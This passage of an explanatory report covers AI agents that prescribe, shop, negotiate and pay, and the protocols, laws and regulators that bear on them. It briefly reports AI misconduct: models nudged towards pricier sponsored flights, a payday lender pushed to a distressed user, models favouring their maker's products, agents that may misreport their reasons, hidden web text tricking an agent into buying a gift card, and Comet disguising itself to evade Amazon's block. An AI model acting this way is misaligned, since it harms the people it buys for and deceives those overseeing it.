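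Mello considers most of the drugs in the renewal pilot low-risk and worries more about "scope creep", where approving one use of AI quickly leads to approving many others. That has largely happened. In April 2026, Utah approved a second company, Legion Health, to renew some psychiatric drugs, and first prescriptions for acne followed within six months.

### Which safeguard limits harm more

The short list of drugs does more to limit harm in Nolla's pilot. It limits how serious a mistake can be from the first patient, and it does not loosen after 500 patients. At the upper bound of 0.6%, 10,000 acne patients could receive 60 seriously wrong prescriptions. Most of these mistakes would probably cause irritated skin or some weeks of useless treatment, and a patient can stop using a cream. Sixty such mistakes with a blood thinner could cause strokes and fatal bleeding, and a physician who reviewed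 them a week later might be too late to prevent the harm.

Of the two safeguards, only staged review could reveal how often the AI chooses badly from the list or detect a pattern of wrong diagnoses. But it directly prevents harm only while physicians approve prescriptions before they are issued. Once review happens after that point, it mostly limits how long a fault lasts.

Doctronic's pilot depends much more on review because its drug list is long, which gives the people who write it more chances to include an unsafe drug. A human clinician has already prescribed each drug, and a pharmacist can question the renewal. Still, the original list included flecainide, a heart drug that can cause dangerous heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative that can be addictive. Utah later removed both.

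Expansion would weaken the list as a safeguard. Nolla is exploring birth control, and Fadul hopes eventually to treat patients from the age of 13. Some contraceptive pills raise the risk of blood clots, and 500 successful acne prescriptions would provide no evidence about that risk. A new type of drug or patient should therefore start at the first stage, as each group of drugs now does in Doctronic's pilot.

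## Experiments with buying agents: how bias becomes a purchase

Nolla's system chooses from a handful of creams, so a poor choice seldom does much damage. A shopping agent can choose among thousands of products and sellers. It can stay within the customer's budget and permissions and still favour one seller, or pay more on behalf of some customers than others. Researchers test for this by giving agents the same shopping task many times and varying the details.

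Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop. Each page showed eight products in two rows of four, based on Amazon listings. For each of eight categories, such as toothpaste and washing machines, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page. They shuffled the products, altered prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and added labels such as "Sponsored" at random. They then showed the pages to Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and had each model pick a product for a typical person. Because positions and labels were random, the researchers could measure how much each affected the choice.

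The models almost always obeyed simple instructions about budget, colour or brand. They were less reliable at spotting a small advantage. When one product was slightly cheaper than otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 missed it about 9% of the time.

### Position on the page

All three models chose products in the top row more often, but they differed on columns. GPT-4.1 favoured the far left, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle and Gemini 2.5 Flash the right. Claude was about five times as likely to buy a product when it was moved from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row. Telling the models to ignore position barely reduced the bias, and it remained when they received a plain text list. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official version, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. A seller could therefore suddenly lose sales even if the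 product and the page stayed the same.

Position still matters for some newer models. In a later poster, also titled *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues report that position effects differ between Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro.

Other research suggests that position has less effect on more capable models. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) had 28 models choose between hotel rooms in New York, showing each set of rooms in two different orders. Five models took the first room listed 88% to 100% of the time, and all five were small models that anyone can download. The others, including GPT-5.4, mostly chose based on the rooms themselves. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models and found that position affected the final choice mainly when the models did little reasoning first. Reasoning costs money, so a cheap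 shopping service may well be more biased than an expensive one.

### From a small bias to a market share

Even a small position effect can matter to a seller if many purchases share it. Allouah and colleagues used a standard model of choice in which each product has a score, and its chance of selection is

chance for one product = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) for all eight products

Being in the top row raised a product's score least for Gemini 2.5 Flash, by 0.344. Suppose eight sellers offer the same product at the same price, four in each row. Since e^0.344 is about 1.41, a seller in the top row gets on average 1.41 ÷ (4 × 1.41 + 4) = 14.6% of sales, and one in the bottom row gets 10.4%. Nobody could notice this difference in a single purchase, but over 100,000 purchases a top-row seller would make about 4,300 more sales than a bottom-row seller.

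If the shop shuffles the order for every customer, the bias cancels out and each seller gets 12.5% of purchases, but with a fixed order the bias remains however many purchases there are.

Reviews can widen the gap. For the same model, the number of reviews added 0.501 × ln(reviews) to a product's score. Suppose reviews build up in proportion to sales, and call the eventual difference in score between the rows x. Top-row sellers then sell e^x times as much and have e^x times as many reviews, so

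x = 0.344 + 0.501x, which gives x ≈ 0.69

Since e^0.69 is about 2, the top-row sellers end up selling twice as much.

| Order of products | Each top-row seller's share | Each bottom-row seller's share |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled for every customer | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Fixed | 14.6% | 10.4% |
| Fixed, after reviews have built up | 16.6% | 8.4% |

This calculation assumes that every customer uses the same model and that sellers do not respond. In practice, a seller in the bottom row could cut its price, and customers would use models with different biases. But a shop that ranks products by sales would keep the early leaders at the top.

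Some simulations assume much stronger position effects. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) gives position a weight of up to 1.30, while quality and price together have a range of about 0.15. This is hard to reconcile with Kireyev's results, in which price and quality drove the choices of the more capable models.

### Taking the first offer

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), most of them at Microsoft, put agents on both sides of a simulated market. Customers' agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, received offers and paid. The largest market had 100 invented customers and 300 invented businesses.

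Every model tended to accept the first offer it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time and rarely choosing the third. GPT-4.1 was the least biased, choosing the first contractor to make an offer 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time. The stronger models showed little bias towards the top of the search results, so a business gained more by replying quickly than by appearing first in the list.

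Taking the first of several equally good offers costs the customer nothing, so these rates do not prove harm, which depends on what the agent missed. Bansal and colleagues valued a suitable order at twice its average price, and an order that lacked anything the customer required at zero. A suitable meal with an average price of $11 is therefore worth $22 to the customer. An agent that buys it for $12 gains the customer $10, but if a $9 offer arrives a minute later, the customer has missed another $3. If the $12 meal comes without the outdoor seating the customer required, the customer loses $12.

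Such mistakes did more harm when the lists of search results were longer. When the number of results rose from three to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted their early offers. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current agents may do better.

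A deployer can still act before a better model is available. It could set its payment software to block payment until three offers have arrived or ten minutes have passed. This is an execution limit, like the cap on refunds, but the agent would still have to compare the offers properly.

### Labels and sales talk

Labels also changed the models' choices in the mock shop. For a product with a 10% chance of being chosen, a "Sponsored" label lowered that chance to 8% or 9%. An "Overall Pick" label, the shop's own endorsement, raised it to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model. Besbes and colleagues report effects in the same directions for the newer models. A shop that earns less from advertising to agents therefore has a reason to start charging for endorsements.

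Sellers can also influence agents through a product's description. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured this influence in money. They showed a model two matched products, added a sales sentence to one of them, and raised its price until the model chose it only half the time. The size of that price increase shows how much the sentence was worth to the seller. These are some of the results for headphones:

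| Sentence added | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6% | 0% or less | 0% |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." | 22.3% | 7.6% | 0% |

On $130 headphones, the best-seller claim let the seller charge GPT-4o about $17 more. This could be rational, since a popular product may be better. The effect in the last row is harder to defend, because the rival product carried the sentence "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", which states the same fact in different words.

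The percentages also depend on how strongly a model reacts to price, so Claude's low figures do not prove that it ignored the claims. At equal prices, it usually chose the product that experts recommended. Most of these models are old, and the size of the effect in newer ones is uncertain. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) tests GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but in areas selected for large effects in earlier runs, so it uses those results only to show the direction of the effect.

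A model can also favour a product without help from the seller. The AI publication Latent Space asked current leading models for recommendations in 161 product categories. For coding agents, the models tended to recommend their own maker's product, though some GPT models recommended Claude. In 28 categories, one product dominated across all the models. The models only made recommendations, but an agent that buys what it recommends would turn them into sales.

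### When one side has a weaker agent

The shoppers in all these experiments were imaginary, but Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real people and their belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received a $100 budget. Their agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without consulting the employees.

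Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The participants did not know about this difference. They actually exchanged goods in only one market, an all-Opus one with 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

Anthropic compared the same items across the four markets and estimated that an Opus agent sold an item for $2.68 more than a Haiku agent and bought one for $2.45 less. The average price was about $20. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. People with Opus also completed about two more deals than people with Haiku.

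In the real market, participants bought an average of 2.7 items and sold 2.7. Someone trading that much with Haiku would have ended up about $14 worse off than with Opus (2.7 × $2.45 + 2.7 × $2.68), and would probably also have missed some deals.

People with weaker agents did not seem to notice the disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 participants who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could be due to chance. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices, so people could not easily make up for a weaker model with better instructions.

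The participants were volunteers from one AI company, trading cheap goods with colleagues, and the price estimates cover only completed deals. If Opus was better at finding good opportunities, the estimates may overstate its bargaining skill. But other experiments also found an advantage for stronger models. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), GPT-5.2 took a larger share of the gains than the smaller GPT-5-mini, both as buyer and as seller. The gap between models was about 17 percentage points, while differences in patience produced a gap of about 40, so a stronger model does not guarantee a better deal. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) also found that larger models bargained better, and that the seller's model affected the result more than the buyer's. If that holds in real markets, a company with a strong sales agent could get better deals from its customers, whatever agents they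 use.

### What an audit of purchases has to compare

Suppose a travel company gives subscribers a strong booking agent and everyone else a weak one. Both agents find a suitable room every time, so a bias audit of their success rates gives a perfect impact ratio of 1.0. But subscribers pay on average $5 above the price of the cheapest suitable room and other customers pay $20 above it, a $15 difference that the audit doesn't measure.

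Checking the agents' answers for errors might not reveal it either. As *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) points out, a response can be accurate and balanced and still steer someone towards what a business wants to sell. An audit of actions therefore has to look at what happened to people's money:

- **Prices paid.** The auditor compares what different groups paid for equivalent goods, and repeats the same tasks with each model the company uses.
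- **Offers missed.** The auditor compares each purchase with the best suitable offer available at the time. This requires a log of the offers the agent received and the order in which they arrived, because a receipt shows only the winner.
- **Harm to people who never used the agent.** The auditor shuffles the order of products and checks whether sellers' shares change. In the fixed-order example, a bottom-row seller loses about a sixth of its sales without ever having dealt with the company that runs the agent.

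Customer satisfaction is a poor substitute for these measurements, since people with Haiku as their agent were as satisfied with the fairness of their deals as everyone else. Complaints are no better, because a seller is unlikely to know why an agent passed it over.

Deciding what counts as a good purchase is the hard part. On identical tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. The more expensive rooms may suit a customer who cares a lot about quality. Kireyev estimated that GPT-5.4 would pay $107 more for one extra point on a ten-point review scale, while GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in the same family, would pay $500. The published estimates he collected for people range from $0 to about $61 a point, though they come from different kinds of studies. The amounts for models also changed with the wording of the task. A company could first ask customers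 a few questions about such trade-offs, then audit the agent against their answers instead of the lowest price.

### What an explanation can still do

The models in the mock shop had to explain their reasoning before buying, but a product's position on the page still affected their choices. Detecting that a seller gets 14.6% of sales instead of 12.5% requires many purchases and shuffling the order of products on the page, because no explanation of a single purchase can reveal the difference.

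An explanation is more useful to someone disputing one purchase. If an agent wrote that it chose a room because it had free cancellation, and the hotel then refuses to cancel, the customer knows which promise to check. A saved copy of the listing is stronger evidence for a refund, since an agent can misreport its reasons. If the listing promised free cancellation, the customer has a complaint against the hotel; otherwise the agent misread the listing, and the complaint is against the company that supplied the agent.

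Asking for a comparison before the purchase can also change what an assistant recommends. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated a test in which an assistant's instructions nudged it towards a sponsored flight costing about twice as much as the alternative. Ten openly available models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the average fell to 1.0%.

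The request takes only a sentence, but the user has to know to make it. It also works best when the options differ in something a table can show, such as price. In another test, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted a payday lender to a user in financial distress in all 200 trials. Maier and colleagues do not expect price comparison to solve that problem.

### Fairness or limits first

There is a good case for limiting actions first. A spending cap works from the first day and doesn't require agreement on what a fair price is. An agent that orders $5,000 of the wrong goods does more damage than one that overpays by $2.45. The evidence of harm from biased choices is also incomplete. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) notes that most research on AI product recommendations relies on queries researchers wrote rather than on the apps consumers use.

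*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes experiments with 2,012 people in which a persuasive chatbot got many more of them to choose sponsored e-books. When the researchers offered participants $1 in place of the book, they found no significant sign that the persuaded group valued their books less. This is a rather weak test of regret, but it is a reason not to assume that every influenced purchase leaves the buyer worse off.

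However, limits on actions would not have helped the people whose agent was Haiku. Their agents could have stayed within budget, traded only what their owners wanted to trade, kept perfect logs, and still got worse prices. A spending cap limits an agent's total spending but doesn't stop it from spending more for one group than another. The losses are small per purchase, but they can recur for years and would fall mostly on people who cannot afford a better agent.

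A company with limited time should probably set the cap first, because it prevents the largest losses. It should also log the offers from the start, since it cannot reconstruct them later for an audit. Some fairness measures are themselves limits on actions that software can enforce. Shuffling a list before the agent reads it prevents sellers from having a lasting advantage because of their position, but also discards any useful information in the ranking. Requiring a minimum number of offers reduces the advantage of replying first.

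Neither measure makes a weak agent bargain as well as a strong one. A company could use the same model for all its customers' negotiations, or at least tell customers with the cheaper model how the prices it gets compare with the stronger model's. Telling them costs less, but only customers who can afford to switch can act on the information.

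## Purchases by AI agents: whose permission counts and how it is proved

An agent can buy something its user never agreed to, even if it finds a good price. When a person shops online, clicking "buy" accepts the shop's offer, starts the payment and leaves evidence that the customer wanted those goods. When an agent clicks the same button, the click proves only that some software had access to the customer's account.

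The customer wants the agent to stay within its instructions. Before it sends anything, the shop wants to know that the customer won't disown the order. The bank wants to know that the customer agreed to the payment, because it may otherwise have to refund it. The instruction often exists only in the customer's chat with the agent. Shops, card issuers and card networks do not routinely exchange information about what a customer authorised an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). EMVCo, the body that manages chip card standards, has released a draft framework to fill this gap.

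### Signing the instruction, the basket and the payment

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, is a more detailed attempt. Google has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops login standards. The current version, described in *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, relies on digital signatures. A signer uses a secret key to compute a code from a document, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the code came from the secret key and that the document hasn't changed since.

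AP2 calls a signed authorisation a mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the shop, while a payment mandate covers how it may pay and goes to the companies that handle the money. Either can be open, meaning it lists conditions, or closed, meaning it approves one particular purchase.

Suppose a customer tells an agent to buy "running shoes under $120 by Friday" and then goes to work. The purchase would proceed roughly like this:

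1. The agent tells the customer what it thinks it should buy and drafts the open mandates. They might specify running shoes, a limit of $120 and a particular card.
2. The customer reads the conditions on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls, and approves them, for example with a fingerprint. This signs the open mandates. They contain the agent's public key, so another agent cannot use them, and should expire as soon as the task allows.
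3. The agent chooses a pair for $112. The shop returns a signed checkout, which lists the goods and the price.
4. The agent closes both mandates and signs them with its own key. Each contains a hash of the checkout, a short code computed from its contents. If someone later changed the size in the checkout, the hash would no longer match.
5. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment mandate against the customer's conditions and releases a payment credential.
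6. The shop checks the hash and compares the basket with each condition. Its payment processor checks that the credential is for this purchase.
7. The shop and the processor each return a receipt stating whether they accepted the mandate.

Ordinary code must run all these checks, even if the shop uses a language model to talk to customers' agents. AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, so the $120 cap is an execution limit that does not depend on the agent's memory.

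| Signed record | Who signs | What it proves | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open mandates | The customer | The customer approved these conditions | Whether the conditions cover everything the customer wanted |
| Checkout | The shop | The shop offered these goods at this price | Whether the right goods arrived |
| Closed mandates | The agent | This agent accepted this basket and payment | Whether it chose well |
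| Payment receipt | The payment processor | The processor accepted or rejected the payment | Whether the customer is entitled to a refund |

AP2 also lets a shop or wallet rely on a trusted list of agent providers instead of the customer's signature. The evidence of the customer's consent is then weaker, because it comes from the company whose agent may have made a mistake.

If the customer is available, they can sign the final basket themselves, though AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* acknowledges that an ordinary online checkout often works just as well. The mandates are more useful when the customer is away. In the documentation's example, an agent waits for concert tickets to go on sale and may spend up to $1,000 on two.

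Separating the mandates protects privacy because the companies handling the payment receive a hash of the checkout and do not need to see the basket. With a hash alone, a company could still work out what was in the basket by hashing many likely baskets and looking for a match. AP2 therefore requires the shop to use a type of signature that contains a random element, which makes the hash unpredictable.

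AP2 forbids an agent to present open mandates again unless it has received a rejection for the previous attempt, but relies on the agent to comply. A faulty agent might buy a $112 pair from one shop and then use the same open mandates to buy a $115 pair from another. Each shop would see a basket under $120 and approve it, and the customer would have spent $227. The wallet is better placed to prevent this because it receives both payment requests, but it would have to keep a record of the mandates it has already honoured.

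### The wrong size

The shoes arrive on Thursday. They are a US size 9, and the customer takes a 10. The signed record narrows down what went wrong, but less than one might hope:

| What happened | Signed conditions | Signed basket | Who seems to be at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer never gave a size, and the agent guessed | No size | Size 9 | The agent, though it broke no signed condition |
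| The customer typed "size 10" in the chat, but the agent omitted it from the conditions | No size | Size 9 | The agent, and perhaps the customer for not noticing |
| The conditions required size 10, but the shop accepted a basket with size 9 | Size 10 | Size 9 | The agent and the shop |
| The shop packed the wrong box | Size 10 | Size 10 | The shop |

The first two cases leave identical signed records. They can be told apart only from the chat, which is not part of either mandate. The agent's provider may be the only company with a copy of the chat, and it is also the company the customer is likely to blame, so an independent action log would help. In the last case, the signatures prove that the shop promised a size 10, but the customer still needs a photograph or a return to prove what was in the box.

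The second case also depends on how carefully people read the conditions before they sign. The experiments with permission prompts suggest that many will approve a screen that omits the size, and their signature makes the omission look deliberate. An agent that buys shoes should therefore refuse to proceed without a size. A shop can also help, because AP2 allows it to bring the customer back to confirm the details when a request does not identify a specific product. But each extra question gives the customer a chance to abandon the purchase, so shops have a reason to limit them.

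Specifying a size in the conditions is enough only if everyone interprets it the same way. A US men's 10 is roughly a British 9. If the condition just says "10" and a British shop offers its own size 10, the software will find a match and the customer will receive shoes about a size too big. AP2 lets developers add new types of condition, but they must define the data and exactly how to check it.

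The other two conditions are also ambiguous. "By Friday" could mean that the agent must order by Friday or that the shoes must arrive by then. The expiry time on a mandate enforces only the first meaning. If delivery adds $9.95 to the $112 price, the purchase would pass a check on the price of the shoes but fail a check on the total payment of $121.95.

If the customer disputes the payment, the shop or the agent can produce the checkout mandate, and an investigator can use the hashes to match it to the payment. AP2 does not specify how a bank should obtain these records, how long anyone must keep them or who should win the dispute. Contracts, card-network rules and the law govern those matters.

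Shops also have to decide which protocol to support. *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents* (Dina, 2026) reports that Sierra, Meta, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart are backing the new standard, although Stripe and Shopify already use a rival run by Visa. In a British survey reported in The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*, uncertainty about standards was the most cited barrier to preparing for purchases by AI agents, named by 39% of respondents.

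### Who bears the loss in the United States

American law has recognised contracts made by software for more than 25 years. Every state except New York has enacted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Such programs can form a binding contract even if nobody knew about the particular deal. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 prevents a court from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

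The customer will therefore probably have to accept that they bought a size 9, at least if their signed conditions did not mention size. In ordinary agency law, an agent is a person or company, and a shop may have to bear the consequences if a human agent exceeds their instructions. Courts, however, have generally treated software as the user's tool, which makes the user responsible for what it orders. That approach made sense for a program that reordered printer paper when stocks ran low. It is less obviously fair when the user could not have predicted the software's choice, and the law on AI agents is unsettled.

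The 1999 act lets an individual cancel a transaction after making an error with somebody else's electronic agent, such as a shop's website, if the software gave no opportunity to correct it. This rule fits badly here because the customer's own agent made the error. Another rule may be more useful. If two parties agree on a procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, that party can sometimes escape the consequences of an error the procedure would have caught. A customer whose signed conditions required size 10 could argue that AP2 was such a procedure and that the shop failed to follow it. It is uncertain whether a court would accept this argument.

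A different set of rules, Regulation E, determines whether the bank must refund a debit card payment or electronic transfer from a consumer's account. A payment is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. If a thief uses a stolen debit card, the consumer's loss is limited to $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of discovering the theft.

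A consumer who hands over the card willingly is in a much worse position. If they lend it to a relative for a $120 purchase and the relative spends $400, they are liable for the full $400 unless they had already told the bank that the relative no longer had permission. A bank could argue that the same rule applies when a consumer gives an agent access to an account. The consumer could reply that the rule is about people who receive a card, and software is not a person. But a payment also counts as unauthorised only if another person started it, so this reply could leave the consumer no better off.

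The question is harder when a criminal manipulates the agent, for example with hidden text on a web page that tricks it into buying the criminal a gift card. Regulation E protects consumers when a criminal obtains their card or login by fraud, but here the criminal obtained neither and only influenced an agent that already had access to them. The consumer's case seems stronger than in the wrong-size example, because the criminal intended to steal and the consumer got nothing.

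Credit cards have a separate limit of $50 on what the cardholder owes for unauthorised use. The limit does not apply if the person or agent using the card had apparent authority, meaning that the cardholder's behaviour made it look as though they had permission. Under the card networks' own dispute schemes, a shop can lose the money if it sends the wrong goods, but it has a good defence if it sent exactly what the agent ordered.

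The agent's provider or its model's developer might also be liable, but their terms of service may limit what a customer can recover, and few customers would sue over a $112 pair of shoes. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that essential gaps remain in the law on agents' liability, especially for model developers.

### Britain and the European Union

The wrong size is a smaller problem in Britain and the EU, because consumers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. The customer would get the $112 back but might have to pay for return postage. In the United States, no general federal rule gives online shoppers this right, so whether the customer gets a refund often depends on the shop's returns policy.

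The right to cancel does not cover some things an agent might buy, such as hotel bookings and concert tickets for a particular date. A British customer whose agent buys $1,000 of tickets for the wrong night could lose most or all of that money, whereas the same mistake with shoes would lose them a few pounds. It would make sense to let agents buy returnable goods within a limit and require the customer's approval for each purchase that cannot be cancelled.

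The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 generally require a bank to refund an unauthorised transaction by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to cover up to £35 after a loss or theft, or the whole amount if they were grossly negligent. The EU directive behind these rules has a similar scheme with a €50 limit. A bank must be able to prove that it authenticated the payment, and a record that somebody used the customer's card or login does not necessarily prove consent.

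A customer can consent to a series of payments in advance, but the rules are not clear on how this applies when an AI agent chooses the payments. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, gives the example of a user who allows an agent to spend £100 a month. The user has not agreed to any particular purchase, so it is unclear which purchases would count as unauthorised. The firm suggests that regulators might divide authorisation into stages, starting with the user's permission for the agent to act within specified limits.

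Under that approach, a £112 payment would plainly be unauthorised, and a £90 payment for the wrong shoes would probably be authorised. A signed payment mandate would help prove the limit, but it would do little for a customer who complains that the agent spent the £90 badly, because that is a dispute about the quality of the service.

An older protection covers customers who agree to a payment without knowing its exact amount, such as when they leave a card with a hotel. They can claim a refund from the bank within eight weeks if the shop or hotel takes more than they could reasonably have expected. An agent's user could perhaps rely on this if the agent had no clear spending limit, although a high limit would make a high price easier to expect.

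Contract law can depend on what a party knew, which is hard to establish when software makes the deal. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), software had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price, and Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whether the seller knew that the buyers were making a mistake. The court looked at what the programmer had known, because the program always gave the same output for the same input. English courts often find such decisions persuasive, but this method is hard to apply to a language model, since no programmer decided how it would respond to a particular offer.

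The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It covers injuries, damaged property and lost personal data but not purely financial loss, so it will not help someone whose agent merely buys the wrong thing.

### What British regulators expect

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises financial firms and their treatment of customers. On 24 November 2026 it published its expectations for firms and technology companies in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), the FCA is most concerned about agents that not only give information but also move money, arrange borrowing or make investments.

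A regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for meeting their obligations, whether the firm built the AI system or bought it. They must understand how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates and which controls it needs, in real time and under stress. A bank therefore cannot answer the FCA by blaming its supplier, although it can try to recover losses from that supplier under their contract.

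Firms must also prepare for agents that belong to their customers. A bank should work out how to tell when it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do and how the customer can get help. The FCA asks firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent or made from a digital wallet that an agent controls, and what liabilities they would take on by doing so.

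A cautious bank might refuse payments made by AI agents. But under a set of FCA rules called the Consumer Duty, firms must try to achieve good results for ordinary customers, and Freshfields (2026), another law firm, asks whether this effectively requires them to accommodate customers who want autonomous payments. Refusing could also leave the bank knowing even less about what a customer authorised. If customers respond by giving agents their ordinary passwords, the bank will be unable to tell the agent from the customer.

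Technology companies may need the FCA's authorisation, a licence to carry on regulated business, depending on what their agents do. Calling themselves technology providers does not exempt them. The developer of a shopping agent that lists running shoes probably needs no licence. If the developer adds a function that starts payments from customers' bank accounts, that may be a payment service. If the agent also finds a lender for customers who cannot pay at once, that may be credit broking. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) notes that an existing product can become regulated as it gains functions. A company therefore has to reassess whether it needs a licence at each major update.

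In separate guidance for consumers, the FCA says people can give an agent authority by approving each transaction or by setting limits within which it can operate. It also encourages them to find out what protection they would have if a purchase went wrong. That is sensible advice, but an ordinary customer will struggle to follow it when lawyers cannot say which payments would count as unauthorised, and the guidance does not settle that question. In October, PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reported that the regulator planned a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, so more specific rules may follow.

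The FCA had already published a joint statement on personal AI agents, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), on 30 October with the Competition and Markets Authority, the Information Commission (which oversees data protection) and the communications regulator Ofcom. The four regulators explained how existing law applies to these agents and how they would work together. If an agent misled a customer about the price, leaked their address and paid from the wrong account, the customer might have complaints for three different regulators about one purchase.

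On 16 November the same regulators sent ministers a joint letter setting out what they expect of firms that bring personal agents to market. Their cooperation forum published the letter (DRCF, 2026). *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes the regulators' complaint that engagement by firms "has not been consistently early or open". It also points out that the government has no published position on agents that use public services on citizens' behalf. This gap matters because a mistaken benefit claim or tax return can be much harder to correct than a mistaken purchase of shoes.

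### Amazon v. Perplexity

Even clear proof of the customer's consent may not be enough if the shop refuses to deal with agents. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet whose assistant can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Amazon sued Perplexity over this in a federal court in California in November 2025.

Amazon relied on the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, and on a similar California law. It alleged that Perplexity had ignored requests to stop, that Comet's assistant presented itself as an ordinary Chrome browser, and that Perplexity had quickly released an update to get around a technical block. Perplexity replied that the assistant acted for the user and had the same right as the user to visit the shop.

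In March 2026, district court judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that Comet entered password-protected accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's. She granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order barring the assistant from those accounts while the lawsuit continues.

On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit cancelled that order. The judges thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity's tool had "accessed" its servers in the sense of the hacking laws (Law360, *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). In their view, the user accesses the site through the agent (Rijo, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, 2026). The court added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026).

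Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling and called the tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court left its ruling in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)). Under the usual 90-day deadline, Amazon has until 9 December to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. The ruling concerned only the injunction, so the lawsuit can continue in the district court.

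Amazon's best argument is that customers can give permission for their own accounts but not for Amazon's computers. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), which supports this argument, the Ninth Circuit held that a company broke the federal hacking law by continuing to enter Facebook accounts after Facebook had told it to stop, even though the users had agreed. Amazon also has a practical reason to want agents to identify themselves, because a shop that cannot tell an agent from a person does not know when to ask for proof of the customer's instructions.

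Perplexity's best argument is that a shop should not decide which tools its customers use. A customer may ask a friend to place an order, and the shop is no worse off if software places it using the customer's own account and money. Amazon also earns money from advertisements shown to people as they browse, so it has a commercial reason to keep agents out. Its own Buy for Me feature buys goods from other companies' websites on customers' behalf.

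The two cases differ in one way that favours Perplexity. Power Ventures entered the accounts through its own service and used them to promote itself to users' friends, whereas Comet is a browser on the customer's computer. But the language model that chooses what to click runs on remote servers, so the difference is only partial. Courts may find it harder to distinguish Power Ventures' service from agents that work entirely in the cloud while the customer's computer is off.

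Rijo's article overstates the Ninth Circuit's decision when it concludes that no statute now lets retailers bar agents. The court covers only the western states, and it ruled on Amazon's chance of success under particular laws. Amazon can still try to block agents by technical means or enforce its terms of use against customers who use them. The decision also concerned people who shopped through their own accounts, so it would not excuse an agent that cancelled a stranger's booking, as the one at the gym did.

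Requiring agents to identify themselves would address Amazon's strongest practical complaint, but it would also make it easier for shops to exclude them. AP2 lets shops exclude agents because it requires the shop to sign the basket before a purchase can proceed. Comet doesn't need the shop's cooperation because it uses the same pages as a human shopper, but the shop then receives no signed evidence of what the customer wanted.

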